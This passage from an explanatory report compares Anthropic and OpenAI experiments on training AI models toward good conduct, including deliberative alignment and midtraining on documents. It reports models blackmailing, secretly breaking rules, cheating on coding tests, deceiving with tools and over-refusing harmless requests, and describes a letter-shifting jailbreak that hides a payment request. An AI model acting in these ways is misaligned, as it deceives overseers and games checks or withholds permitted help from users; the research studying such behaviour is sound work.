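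The advice experiments started from the finished Claude Sonnet 4, while the document experiments started from base models with much higher blackmail rates, so these figures don't establish that advice works better than documents. The two approaches also seem to add to each other. In a smaller model, documents followed by high-quality chat training improved every measure in a lighter version of the audit, and the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

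### Adding tools to chat training

One of Anthropic's experiments changed the format of safety training more directly. The researchers took reinforcement learning prompts in which a user makes a harmful request and left the user's message unchanged. They added descriptions of tools that were never useful for answering, and more varied system prompts, some of which tried to make the harmful request seem acceptable.

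Mixing these prompts with the simple chats made the model improve faster in the agent tests. The effect was small but statistically significant. Since visible tools alone lowered refusals in the AgentHarm experiment, it makes sense that a model would benefit from seeing tools during safety training. But the researchers added the tools and the new system prompts together, so the result does not show how much the tools contributed. And because the tests measured blackmail and similar misconduct, it is unclear whether the model would refuse users' harmful agent requests more often.

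### Contrary results from OpenAI

Documents that explain good conduct do not always help agents. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an experiment with three copies of a model about the size of o4-mini. One trained on 230,000 documents in which AI systems choose the right action, with explanations of why they reject the alternative. Another trained on documents about AI systems that misbehave, and the third skipped this stage. All three then learned to solve problems in mathematics, coding and related subjects.

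On multiple-choice questions similar to the documents, the copy trained on good conduct did best and the one trained on misconduct did worst. But the three copies did not differ significantly, on average, in the agent tests, which checked whether the models secretly broke rules or cheated on impossible coding tasks.

In the chat tests, training on either set of documents helped or made no difference compared with skipping the stage. On one test of concern for human well-being, the copy trained on stories of misconduct scored higher than the one trained on good conduct. OpenAI suggests that simply making the subject of AI alignment more prominent may explain some of the gains.

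This conflicts with Anthropic's results, but the experiments differ. OpenAI used a dataset of fictional scenarios from earlier research, while Anthropic wrote documents about its own model and constitution. OpenAI also did no safety training after training on the documents, to isolate their effect. OpenAI's results show that giving reasons in documents is not sufficient, but they do not show whether such documents make later safety training more effective.

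A second OpenAI experiment found broad transfer from conversations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues replaced 5% of the usual reinforcement learning data with realistic conversations in which they rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. They trained a comparison model on the usual data alone, with the same amount of computation.

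The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests, with an average improvement of 9.1 percentage points across all 53. Thirty improvements and three declines were statistically significant. The model improved on AgentHarm, where scores were already near the maximum, and became less deceptive when using tools, although the researchers had not specifically trained it to behave well with tools.

The developers also tried to rule out two simple explanations for the gains. A model trained only on health conversations improved on 17 of 19 tests, including tests of cheating at coding, so the training did not need to cover the same subject as the test. They also trained a model on the full set of conversations but rewarded it for general helpfulness. It showed no significant improvement on ten selected tests, while the original method produced significant improvements on seven of them, so more varied prompts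 alone did not produce the gains.

### Reasoning over written rules

OpenAI has also trained models to use its safety rules when they reason about a request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how it did this for its o-series models:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, without safety data.
2. Give it safety-related prompts together with the relevant rules, and collect responses whose reasoning refers to those rules.
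3. Remove the rules from the prompts and fine-tune the model on the prompts, reasoning and answers.
4. Use reinforcement learning with a grader that can see the rules.

The model therefore has to learn the rules and recall them when they apply. In one example, a user encodes a request for untraceable payment methods by shifting every letter 13 places, and tells the model to answer without revealing the decoded text. The reasoning model o1 decodes the request, identifies the rule violation and refuses. The request resembles a content-transformation task, although the user wants an answer to the hidden question.

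OpenAI reports strong generalization to safety scenarios unlike those in training. It also found that o1 resisted disguised harmful requests better than GPT-4o and other models while refusing fewer harmless ones, so a general increase in refusals is unlikely to explain the improvement. But o1 differs from GPT-4o in its reasoning ability as well as its safety training, so comparing them cannot show how much the written rules contributed.

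Reasoning alone does not guarantee refusal. One of the safety-trained reasoning models that Fu, Shahgir and colleagues tested often complied with harmful requests when it had to infer the harm.

### Do reasons transfer better than examples?

The best evidence that explanations help is Anthropic's comparison of two sets of training responses, both written for similar scenarios that resembled the test. Every response avoided misconduct, but training on the set with fuller reasons reduced misbehavior to about 3%, compared with 15% for the other set. More data cannot explain the difference, because Kutasov and colleagues got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with exactly 8,000 responses in each set. Nguyen and colleagues' smaller models also gave fewer unsafe answers when their training included explanations, without any change in model size.

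Still, the extra instructions affected more than the explanations. They told the model to be honest, respect rules and leave important decisions to humans, so the new responses may also have shown better conduct. The final rewriting of the advice data could have improved both the reasons and the recommendations. A researcher could separate these effects by training one copy of a model on the full responses and another on the same responses with only the explanations deleted.

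The advice data may also have worked because it is more varied. Its conversations cover different principles and situations, while the cases that resemble the test share a basic plot. The comparison between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 is even harder to interpret because the models differ in size and in much of their training. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with small and medium-sized Claude models and say they lack systematic evidence on how the methods scale.

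The results from Jagadeesh and colleagues also count against a strong version of the claim. Their training transferred widely even though it only rewarded good conduct in each conversation and didn't teach the model a written set of principles. Good examples may be enough if they are varied and demanding and the reward is specific. Anthropic draws the more moderate conclusion that principles can work better than demonstrations alone, and that combining the two seems to work best.

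None of these experiments measured whether models refuse to summarize, translate or extract information from harmful documents. Learning the reasons for refusing might not increase such refusals. A model that understood OpenAI's 2025 rules would carry out most of these tasks and refuse only in cases such as a stated criminal purpose. Training on refusals without explanations might lead a model to refuse all of them or none. A useful test would therefore include both tasks the model should carry out and tasks it should refuse, and check whether training on explanations helps it tell them apart.
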